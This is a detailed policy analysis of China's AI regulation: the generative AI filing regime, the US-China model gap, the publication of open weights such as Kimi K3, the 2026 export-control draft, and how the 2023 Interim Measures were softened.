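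Some published figures aren't in months. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. That could represent two weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how quickly scores were rising.

Even an accurate figure in months only measures how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. A government worried about losing a race would also want to know how long China will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it to selected users in April 2026. The estimate extrapolates from past trends, so a single strong release could prove it wrong.

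Release dates also don't show how long developers have a model before launching it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. If so, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was larger than the gap between the released ones.

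More recent reports disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. A Mozilla report in September, covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap for open models at four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine. Overall, China is closer to the frontier than at its worst point since 2023, but the estimates for 2026 fall both above and below the earlier seven-month average.

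### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan's 2026 article makes the strongest case that the rules did little damage. It responded to an American dispute over an executive order on AI. President Trump canceled the signing in May 2026, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, with voluntary government testing 30 days before a model's release instead of 90. Sheehan replied that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules.

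In Sheehan's account, policy matters much less than money, research talent and computing power, and China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, but the way China regulated limited the damage. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, reused tools from earlier rules, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write.

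This is a clear counterexample to the claim that serious regulation must make a country fall behind, but it doesn't show that the rules caused no delay. China might have cut the gap to six months with the rules when it would have cut it to four without them. We couldn't tell, because nobody can observe a China with the same companies, researchers and chips but no filing requirement.

China could have narrowed the gap even if the rules slowed its developers. It also narrowed the gap under American chip controls, which have applied since October 2022. Few people would conclude that those controls didn't hinder Chinese developers, and the developers' own complaints suggest that they did.

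Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower can see which methods worked and can train its models on answers from better ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). This help could have offset some of any slowdown the rules caused. The United States, as the leader, would have no better models to learn from if its own rules slowed it down.

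The argument is also limited because the filing rules don't regulate training. We can therefore learn something from the years since 2023 about testing a model before release, which the American order deals with, but very little about capping computing power or licensing large training runs.

Still, the size of the gap roughly limits how much the rules could have slowed Chinese AI. If the filing rules explained all of a six-month gap, then without them China would be level with the United States despite having much less computing power and money. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the latest figures from Stanford's index. Paperwork and political tests seem unlikely to outweigh such differences, so the rules probably account for a small part of the gap.

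Outsiders can't see which companies might have become competitors without the rules. For example, one of the firms that moved from generative AI to industrial uses might have become another DeepSeek. But China still has more than a dozen serious developers of large models, about as many as its supply of chips could plausibly support. Losing a few weaker firms may even have left more chips and engineers for the others.

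Chinese developers may also care less about the frontier gap than American commentators do. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the two countries have different goals, and that Chinese companies aim to spread cheap, efficient models that anyone can adapt. CAISI's results partly support this, since V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Some of the gap in ability may therefore reflect what companies chose to work on.

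### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers could measure the launch delay much better than they have, for example by comparing the release dates of consumer products with those of business products that never reach the public and so need no filing. Suppose Chinese developers offer a new model to businesses on 1 March and to consumers on 1 June, while American developers typically leave one month between the two. The extra two months would be a first estimate of the delay that filing adds. This estimate would be too high if Chinese companies also lacked the chips to serve millions of consumers, so the comparison would work best for companies with plenty of chips.

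Another way to test this is to compare when the same model opens in mainland China and abroad. If a company already sells a chatbot in Singapore, the product is evidently finished, so development delays are unlikely to explain a later launch in China. However, companies also launch abroad first because foreign customers pay more, or later because they have to adapt the product to local laws. Comparing the gap between Chinese and foreign launches for a company's first service with the gap for its later upgrades would help separate these reasons from the effect of the rules, if upgrades do avoid most of the approval process.

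The regulator could largely answer whether the rules have slowed Chinese AI by publishing the date of each application and the number that companies withdrew. A median wait of three weeks would be a minor nuisance, but six months would be a serious obstacle for a startup that needs revenue.

None of this would show whether the wait slowed the next model. To find out, researchers would have to compare how fast laboratories with and without public chatbots improved, after allowing for differences in chips and staff. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so one unusual company, probably DeepSeek, could decide the result. Comparing countries is no easier, because no other country has China's pool of researchers and its chip shortage but lacks its rules.

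### Chips and distillation

Limits on computing power could cause much longer delays for Chinese developers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses before overseas data centers can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this interval is expected to grow to a year or more if the company loses its overseas computing power entirely.

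A longer interval between releases does more harm than a filing wait of similar length, because the delay grows with each generation. On Moonshot's old schedule, its fourth major model from now would come out in 24 months. If every launch in China had to wait four months for approval while training continued, that model would come out in 28 months. With a year between releases, it would come out in 48 months.

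| | Old schedule | Four-month filing wait | Twice the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 12 |
| Second model | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 24 |
| Fourth model | Month 24 | Month 28 | Month 48 |

The four-month wait is an assumption, and it overstates the delay if most upgrades need no new filing. The doubled interval is also uncertain, because it is a forecast from anonymous sources about a complete loss of access that may not happen, whereas the filing delays of 2023 did happen. Moonshot could also make each model a bigger improvement if it released them less often, and its gap with the frontier would then grow by less than the table suggests.

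Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but it is already behind schedule. One person who spoke about the delay blamed it partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation as a combined threat to Chinese developers. Neither report attributes the delay to the filing rules.

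Chinese companies have adapted to such limits before. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model to process any given piece of text and so takes less computing power to train and run. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times as large. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the American restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but also to give Beijing more reason to develop its own. If Chinese chip makers succeed, the current shortage will matter less, but that won't come in time for a laboratory that needs a large cluster of chips this winter.

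## Can developers release models without this approval?

A Chinese developer can train a model, sell it to businesses, offer it abroad and probably publish its weights without completing the filing. It needs the filing only when it opens a service to the public in mainland China. The state can still stop a release by other means, and since 16 October 2026 developers have had to register some transfers of AI technology abroad before making them.

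### Routes outside the filing

The filing rules don't cover research, internal use, launches abroad or most sales to businesses. For example, a developer that installs its model on a steelmaker's servers to help engineers isn't serving the public unless the steelmaker builds a public app on it.

Chinese authorities can still act against a company that moves abroad, though. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes the case of Manus, an AI agent whose maker moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. An office of the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. Officials used their powers over foreign investment, which are separate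 from the filing.

Export law was also already a constraint. In *AI 企业出海（三）* (April 2026), the lawyers 刘, 蒋 and colleagues described two overlapping systems. One is a catalogue of technologies whose export the state bans or licenses, and the other controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. In their view, regulators had been looking more closely at core AI technology since 2025, and not only at changes of ownership.

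### Does publishing weights count as offering a service?

Developers can probably release model weights without this approval. The Interim Measures regulate the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, and weights produce no text or images until someone runs them. On this reading, the provider is whoever runs the model for the public. If a startup in Hangzhou downloads another company's weights and builds a public chatbot, the startup needs the filing, or an app registration if the model already has a filing.

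The Measures define a provider so broadly that an official could read them more strictly and argue that putting weights on a Chinese website, free for anyone to download, is an offer to the public, as a chatbot is. The argument would be weaker for weights on a foreign site. It would be much stronger if the download page also let visitors chat with the model, since that is a service under any reading. No published ruling appears to settle the question.

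Proposals for new rules suggest that many Chinese scholars see a gap in the current ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a May 2026 roundtable held by a division of the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. The lowest level would add little if the Interim Measures already required a filing before anyone could publish weights.

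Scholars disagree more openly about what the law should be. Huang Li wants to ban publication of weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worries that nobody can recall weights after publication, but also regards open models as infrastructure that matters for sovereignty. A bank or an army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access.

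Developers' practice also suggests that they can publish models without a filing, but it isn't conclusive. Many well-known developers of open models also run chatbots in China, so they may have had filings for the same models. Stronger evidence would be a case where a developer with no filing published a powerful model on a Chinese site and heard nothing from the regulator.

A developer may have good reason to file an open model even if the law doesn't require it. Chinese app makers are likely to prefer a filed model to an unfiled one of similar quality, because building on a filed model lets them use the lighter registration route.

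### Why Chinese developers publish weights

The filing rules could in theory push developers toward open weights. A company that must wait several months to launch a chatbot could publish its model's weights while it waits, and so attract users and investors. The rules probably pushed some companies into industrial AI, as Sheehan reports, but there is much less evidence that they influenced decisions about weights.

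Companies have given commercial reasons for releasing open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 convinced its leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money by selling access to it. Li also said American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company's online interface, so Zhipu had to release open models to enter that market.

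Chip shortages give developers another reason to publish their models' weights. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of the computing power of the United States. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company with few chips struggles to serve users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve users on their own chips.

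The best evidence comes from companies that made different choices under the same rules. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max and, later, the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed. With Qwen 3.8, it published its top model again and sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run it. No known change in the filing rules explains these reversals. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish full weights, while managers cared more about revenue from selling access. Alibaba is also a large cloud company, with more servers than a startup and other services to sell to customers who come for its models.

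A company that publishes its model's weights must still complete the filing if it also wants to offer a public chatbot in China, as DeepSeek and Zhipu do. Commercial reasons are therefore enough to explain most open releases, and the filing had at most a minor influence on them.

The government has also encouraged open releases. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China as "all in" on open AI, and most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Outside developers improve widely used models, which attracts more users. By March 2026 they had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese chip makers also benefit, because they can adapt their chips and software to a published model without its developer's help.

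### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 tested how far this encouragement went. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the world's largest open model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model.

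Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. News of those talks came out on 7 July. Two weeks later, regulators led by the commerce ministry were still consulting companies about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

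Moonshot published the weights while the ministry responsible was considering whether to restrict releases like this one. Officials had at least 11 days' notice of a model that was already famous. There is no public record of a decision to allow it, but officials very probably knew about the release and chose not to stop it. Webster, who thinks the government clearly has the power to stop such releases, draws the same conclusion about K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

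Other officials were promoting open models the same week. On 20 July, an industry ministry representative said that people worldwide had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Three days earlier, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source and also for security and controllability.

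Chinese leaders may have seen little political danger in the release. Webster argues that the police can trace people who use Chinese platforms to organize, with or without AI, and that the weights of Chinese models retain some political restrictions. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and that the one actor that does, the United States, has better models.

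That argument works better for dissidents than for criminals, who could use K3 through a hosting company or rent chips to run it themselves. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. But it was much worse at hacking than the best American models, and attackers also need expertise and money. Officials may have concluded that publishing K3 added little to the threats China already faced.

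Chinese officials may also expect the United States to encounter new dangers first. With Chinese models several months behind, they could watch what goes wrong and block a later release. This would work only if they noticed the danger before a Chinese developer published a model with the same ability, because they can't recall weights that are already public.

Moonshot's 11-day gap between launch and publication gave it a short time to watch how people used the model. Z.ai may have staged the release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that the weights were available. Z.ai had taken part in the summer's talks, so it knew about the government's concerns. A company can delay releasing weights for safety or to sell access first, and the timing alone doesn't show which reason mattered to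 Z.ai.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Announcement No. 48 by 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, invites comments on additions to the existing catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The additions are not yet in force, but until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies.

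Preparation of the draft began in the first half of 2026, so the draft wasn't a response to K3, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the text changed over several months and included many of the companies' suggestions.

Exporting a model's core technology would require a license if the model used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. A model trained on what China classes as "important data" would also need a license, whatever its size. The state would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

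The size condition will probably matter more than the training condition, because Chinese companies design their models to use only some of their parameters for each token (a short piece of text). A common estimate of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is roughly an eighth of the limit, but the model's size would still put it under the controls. If the model used all its parameters for each token, training would take about 4.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly five times the limit.

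The ranking condition is harder to plan around. A company can count its model's parameters before launch, but the model's rank depends on which tests are used and on what competitors release that month.

荣 applied the draft to four leading models:

| Model | Condition it meets | Weights | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published | Exempt, because already public |
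| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion parameters | Published | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (1.6 trillion parameters) | Published | Exempt, because already public |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion parameters | Closed | Controls apply |

The official notice exempts published technology. Future open releases would get an automatic license, which lets a developer go ahead almost immediately after reporting the export. The ministry's spokesperson explained this in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text published the same day. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the treatment of past and future open models the same way.

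For a closed model, the export license requirement would depend on how a foreign customer gets access to it. If a bank in Jakarta used ERNIE 5.0 through an online interface, a website or an app, Baidu would need no license. If Baidu installed the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it could get an automatic license. If it installed the model on the bank's servers, it would probably need an ordinary license, which officials could refuse.

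### A brake on releases or a record of them?

So far, the system mainly records releases of open weights. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they report who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The notice sets no waiting period and lists no grounds for refusal.

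The form suits a sale better than a public release, since a company that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them. Officials still seem to apply registration to open models. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, published models and licensed them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) dates that report to 22 October, six days after the announcement. Registration that quick would hardly affect a release schedule.

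The two successes reported by a state-affiliated account are a small and favorable sample. The account had a reason to reassure the industry and would have been less likely to mention a company whose registration had stalled. It also didn't name the registered models, so we can't tell whether either was powerful enough to worry officials.

The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the registration duty remains and the proposed license rules don't yet apply. Chinese companies have continued to release models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which is well below the size limit but could still come under the controls if it ranks high enough.

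Registration could later slow releases. The generative AI filing also began as record-keeping, and officials turned it into approval without changing its name. The export system would make this easier, because officials could withdraw the automatic license from a particular kind of model. They would then need to judge which models are too dangerous to publish, but the information that companies must register doesn't include safety test results.

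The final rules would slow transfers of closed models from the start. But the draft is milder than what officials discussed in the summer, when they considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. The draft exempts nearly every common way of selling that access.

### Safety, hacking or keeping technology at home?

Observers disagree about the purpose of the controls. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, interprets the July talks as a sign of concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. The US government had briefly restricted Anthropic's newest models for the same reason in June. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who say the catalogue protects national security and keeps core technologies from leaving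 the country.

The draft gives some support to the cyber explanation. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson warned that malicious groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure and said AI must remain under human control.

But most of the details fit the aim of keeping valuable technology at home better than they fit safety. The ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a lead. It would make sense for safety only if the technology had become harmless or so common that controls no longer helped. The AI list includes chip design and the connections between chips in large clusters, and the same announcement covers solar panel manufacturing. In the summer, officials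 also suggested treating leaks and theft of AI technology as offenses under the National Security Law.

The leniency toward open weights is even harder to explain as a safety measure. A developer could publish a powerful model for everyone, including criminals, with an automatic license, but would need an ordinary license to install a closed model for one foreign bank. The government may think the benefits of open models outweigh this risk. The ministry also promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries agreed to found in July. Membership is little indication of whether a country would use a dangerous model safely, so diplomacy is the more likely reason for this exception.

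The ban on malicious-code technology could still change this. Many general models that write software can also write malware, and exporters can't get a license of any kind, automatic or otherwise, for a banned technology. The ban will hardly affect open releases if officials apply it only to specialized attack tools, but it could prevent the public release of a successor to K3 if they apply it to any general model that can produce working attack code. The lawyers who took part in the discussions say the companies want clearer guidance on how the rules will work.

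## When has Beijing chosen speed over control?

Beijing most clearly chose speed over control between April and July 2023, when it rewrote the draft generative AI rules in developers' favor. It has since made filing quicker and repeatedly put off a general AI law, but it has kept its political checks on the output of public chatbots.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The table compares the April draft, in DigiChina's translation, with the final text in AGORA.

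| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, and services to the public | Services to the mainland public |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
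| Banned answers | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop them promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' real names | Required | Not mentioned |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft required developers to ensure that their training data was true, which was practically impossible with billions of web pages. Under the final text, a developer with false pages in its data complies if it made a serious effort to filter them out. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from judging results to judging conduct.

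The data rule in the original draft would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026). Many early Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama, whose training data included sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit that carry information China censors. The draft applied the phrase "core socialist values" to a model's answers, not to its training data as the article says. However, its data clause required compliance with the Cybersecurity Law, which officials might have used to similar effect. Regulators brought back part of this control over training data in the 2024 technical document but dropped it again in the 2025 standard.

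The draft's three-month deadline was probably less of a burden than it looks. Zhang calls it potentially immense, given what it costs to train a foundation model, but the draft required "optimization training", which usually means much cheaper fine-tuning. Preventing a banned answer from ever coming back was harder, since a model can give different answers to the same question. The final text still requires companies to correct the model but sets no deadline. It also requires them to report illegal content, so the regulator may learn more about failures than it would have under the draft.

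Some of the other deletions changed less than they seem to. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023) lists real-name checks among the duties that regulators removed. But the draft had based these checks on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. And the older algorithm rules still allow fines for some filing violations.

Narrowing the scope mattered more, though the draft's scope was unclear. Its Chinese wording can also mean that the rules covered development only when a company was building a service for the public. If so, the final text clarified the scope without removing any obligation. That clarity still mattered a lot to a laboratory deciding whether to start an expensive training run.

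Article 6 of the draft required a security assessment from every public service, and the final text narrowed that requirement. Sun and Zeng mistakenly treat the assessment as a new demand that balanced the lighter penalties. In practice, officials have kept control by applying the requirement to nearly all public-facing services.

The draft had one article in support of innovation, and the final text has several. Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI in every industry. Article 6 calls for shared computing resources and public platforms for training data, and Article 16 directs regulators to find methods compatible with innovation. A company could hardly enforce any of this in court. Zhang argues that such language still matters in China because officials and judges look to new laws for signs of what the leadership wants.

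### Companies and ministries

According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Baidu, which had opened Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes tied to the industry ministry among those whose views seem to have had influence.

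This is good evidence that companies asked for changes, but weaker evidence that their requests caused the changes. Sun and Zeng infer influence partly from public statements that match the final text. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage, but her work for such clients gives her some incentive to believe this. The timing is also odd, because the CAC approved the Measures on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed. Officials probably either began rewriting before comments closed or kept changing the text until July.

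Other ministries had their own reasons to want a softer rule. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies joined it in issuing the final text. Zhang sees three of them as counterweights to the CAC: the science ministry, the industry ministry, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. The final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not. The science ministry is mainly responsible for that law.

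The NDRC, China's planning agency, signed second, after the CAC, the internet regulator. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a measure of influence, but it is weak evidence here because the ministries appear in the order in which China's cabinet, the State Council, normally lists them. The police ministry and the broadcasting regulator also signed, and neither is known for putting growth first. Still, a rule that needed the NDRC's consent was likely to be friendlier to business than one the CAC wrote alone.

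### A cycle of confidence and fear

Singer and Sheehan explain the 2023 retreat as part of a longer cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically and economically strong, and loosen it when they fear weakness.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
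| 2020 to late 2022 | Roughly level with the United States | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer rules |
| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier | Weak | Mixed |

The first period began with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese startups' share of global equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. The science ministry was in charge, and the CAC played only a small part.

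By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party thought strict rules would do little harm. Regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The CAC took the lead and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.

Then several shocks came close together. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, ChatGPT appeared in November, and protests against Covid lockdowns broke out the same month. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, just before the government published the softened Measures.

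The cycle fits this third period better than the others. Singer and Sheehan write that economic strength and technological confidence moved together until 2025, but the economy was growing steadily from 2017 to 2019, when they say leaders felt behind in AI. The crackdown began in a year of very low growth. The CAC's first response to ChatGPT was the harsh April draft, written when leaders had good reason to feel weak. The cycle may describe the top leadership better than it describes the CAC, whose main job is control whether leaders feel strong or weak.

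### Does the cycle fit 2025 and 2026?

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Chinese AI looked strong, but the economy remained weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening but didn't make a firm prediction, because AI's strength favored tighter control while the weak economy favored looser rules.

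Some of what followed looks like tightening. Authorities reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees handed in their passports. New labeling rules took effect in September 2025. An official quoted in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) counted about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. If that count includes the ministry guidelines the article mentions for using AI in education, commerce and health, it is weak evidence of tightening.

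The government was also pushing AI into the economy faster than before. The State Council's 2025 policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, calls for faster adoption in almost every industry. The target is to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The CAC also cleared almost twice as many services in 2025 as in 2024, based on MLex's figures.

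Regulators softened the companion rule between its December 2025 draft and its April 2026 final text, much as they had softened the Measures in 2023. Confidence in Chinese AI was high when they softened the companion rule, which suggests that the CAC may usually ask for a lot in a draft and settle for less, whatever the leadership's mood.

Accidents also affect how quickly regulators approve new technology. The New York Times reports that regulators slowed approvals of autonomous driving systems after a crash in March 2025 killed three students in a Xiaomi car. The crash is enough to explain that decision without a theory of confidence.

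The theory allows for either outcome when technology and the economy diverge, so the mixed record since 2025 neither confirms nor refutes it. The next year could provide a better test. If American chip restrictions leave Chinese models further behind in 2027 while the economy stays weak, the theory predicts looser rules, and a stricter filing process would count heavily against it.

### Zhang's account of lenient enforcement

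Zhang describes China's AI regulation as strict in controlling information but lenient toward industry in most other respects. The Measures cover copyright, privacy, competition and discrimination, but largely repeat older laws without saying what a developer must do. For example, they forbid infringing copyright in training data but don't define infringement. When Zhang wrote in 2024, no authority had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for harms in these areas.

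In Zhang's view, courts were helping too. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that an image made with the image generator Stable Diffusion could have copyright protection. The presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI in creative work.

Zhang's explanation partly overlaps with the cyclical one, since Zhang also cites the weak economy and American chip controls. But Zhang adds a more lasting reason. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly even in good years.

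A published record of penalties, sorted by year and type of violation, would help show which account is right. Penalties for privacy or copyright violations should have been rare in 2023 and 2024 and become more common after DeepSeek restored confidence if Singer and Sheehan are right, but stayed rare if Zhang is. Waiting times for filings would also help, especially for services with little political content, such as a tool that drafts invoices.

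None of this is public. The faster pace of filings in 2025 fits Zhang's account somewhat better, because a confident regulator might have slowed approvals. Singer and Sheehan instead attribute the pace to the CAC's growing confidence that it can control what models say. They add that a chatbot's slip about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. If officials think this way, confidence can lead them to loosen controls as well as tighten them, which complicates the cycle.

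Companies still describe the rules as a burden. When Zhipu sought a Hong Kong stock listing, it warned investors about the substantial cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations. Listing documents routinely include even unlikely risks, but the warning suggests that companies can't count on leniency. The dispute over whether filing amounts to a license also matters, because even a lenient licensing process can delay a launch.

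### Making filing cheaper

The CAC also had a practical reason to loosen the process: it was struggling with a backlog of filings. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised simpler filing and lower compliance costs in an interview on 12 August 2024. According to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), he also named chips, algorithm frameworks and Chinese-language training data as priorities.

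Based on Cui's figures, filings rose from about 16 a month in the eight months before Zhuang's promise to 25 to 29 a month in the rest of 2024. More companies may have applied, so the promise may not explain the whole increase.

The lighter route for apps probably helped more than any change to the full procedure. Local offices registered 330 apps in 2025. If they had all needed a full filing, the central CAC would have had about three-quarters more cases that year.

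Compliance may not have become easier for companies that train their own models, because the 2025 standard requires less testing of answers but more manual checking of training data.

The state gives up very little control with this kind of loosening. An app that calls a filed model uses a model officials have already tested, so a second full test would mostly repeat the first. We can infer from the loosening that the CAC wanted to save work, but we can learn only a little about how much political risk Beijing would accept for speed.

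### The AI law that hasn't arrived

China has been planning a general AI law since at least 2023, when the State Council put one in its legislative plan. That August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law. Sun and Zeng note that the proposal wasn't limited to services for the public, so it could have covered much of the research and business use that the Measures exempt.

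Officials have kept promising progress on the AI law. The science ministry said in October 2024 that work on it was moving forward in an orderly way, according to MLex's *China's AI legislation is advancing in an orderly manner, ministry says* (2024). But Trivium China reported in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not moved up the State Council's list by the following May. Delegates to the National People's Congress, the legislature, have also proposed bills, but Changhao Wei found no meaningful news of the law in the committees' reports for the year (*Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*).

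In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council promises to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but only in the preface. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills for submission to the legislature and 28 more in preparation. These include laws on blood donation and pharmacists, but none on AI.

After an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026, Caixin reported that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Three days later, the legislature's standing committee finished a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, but no AI law. It also ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

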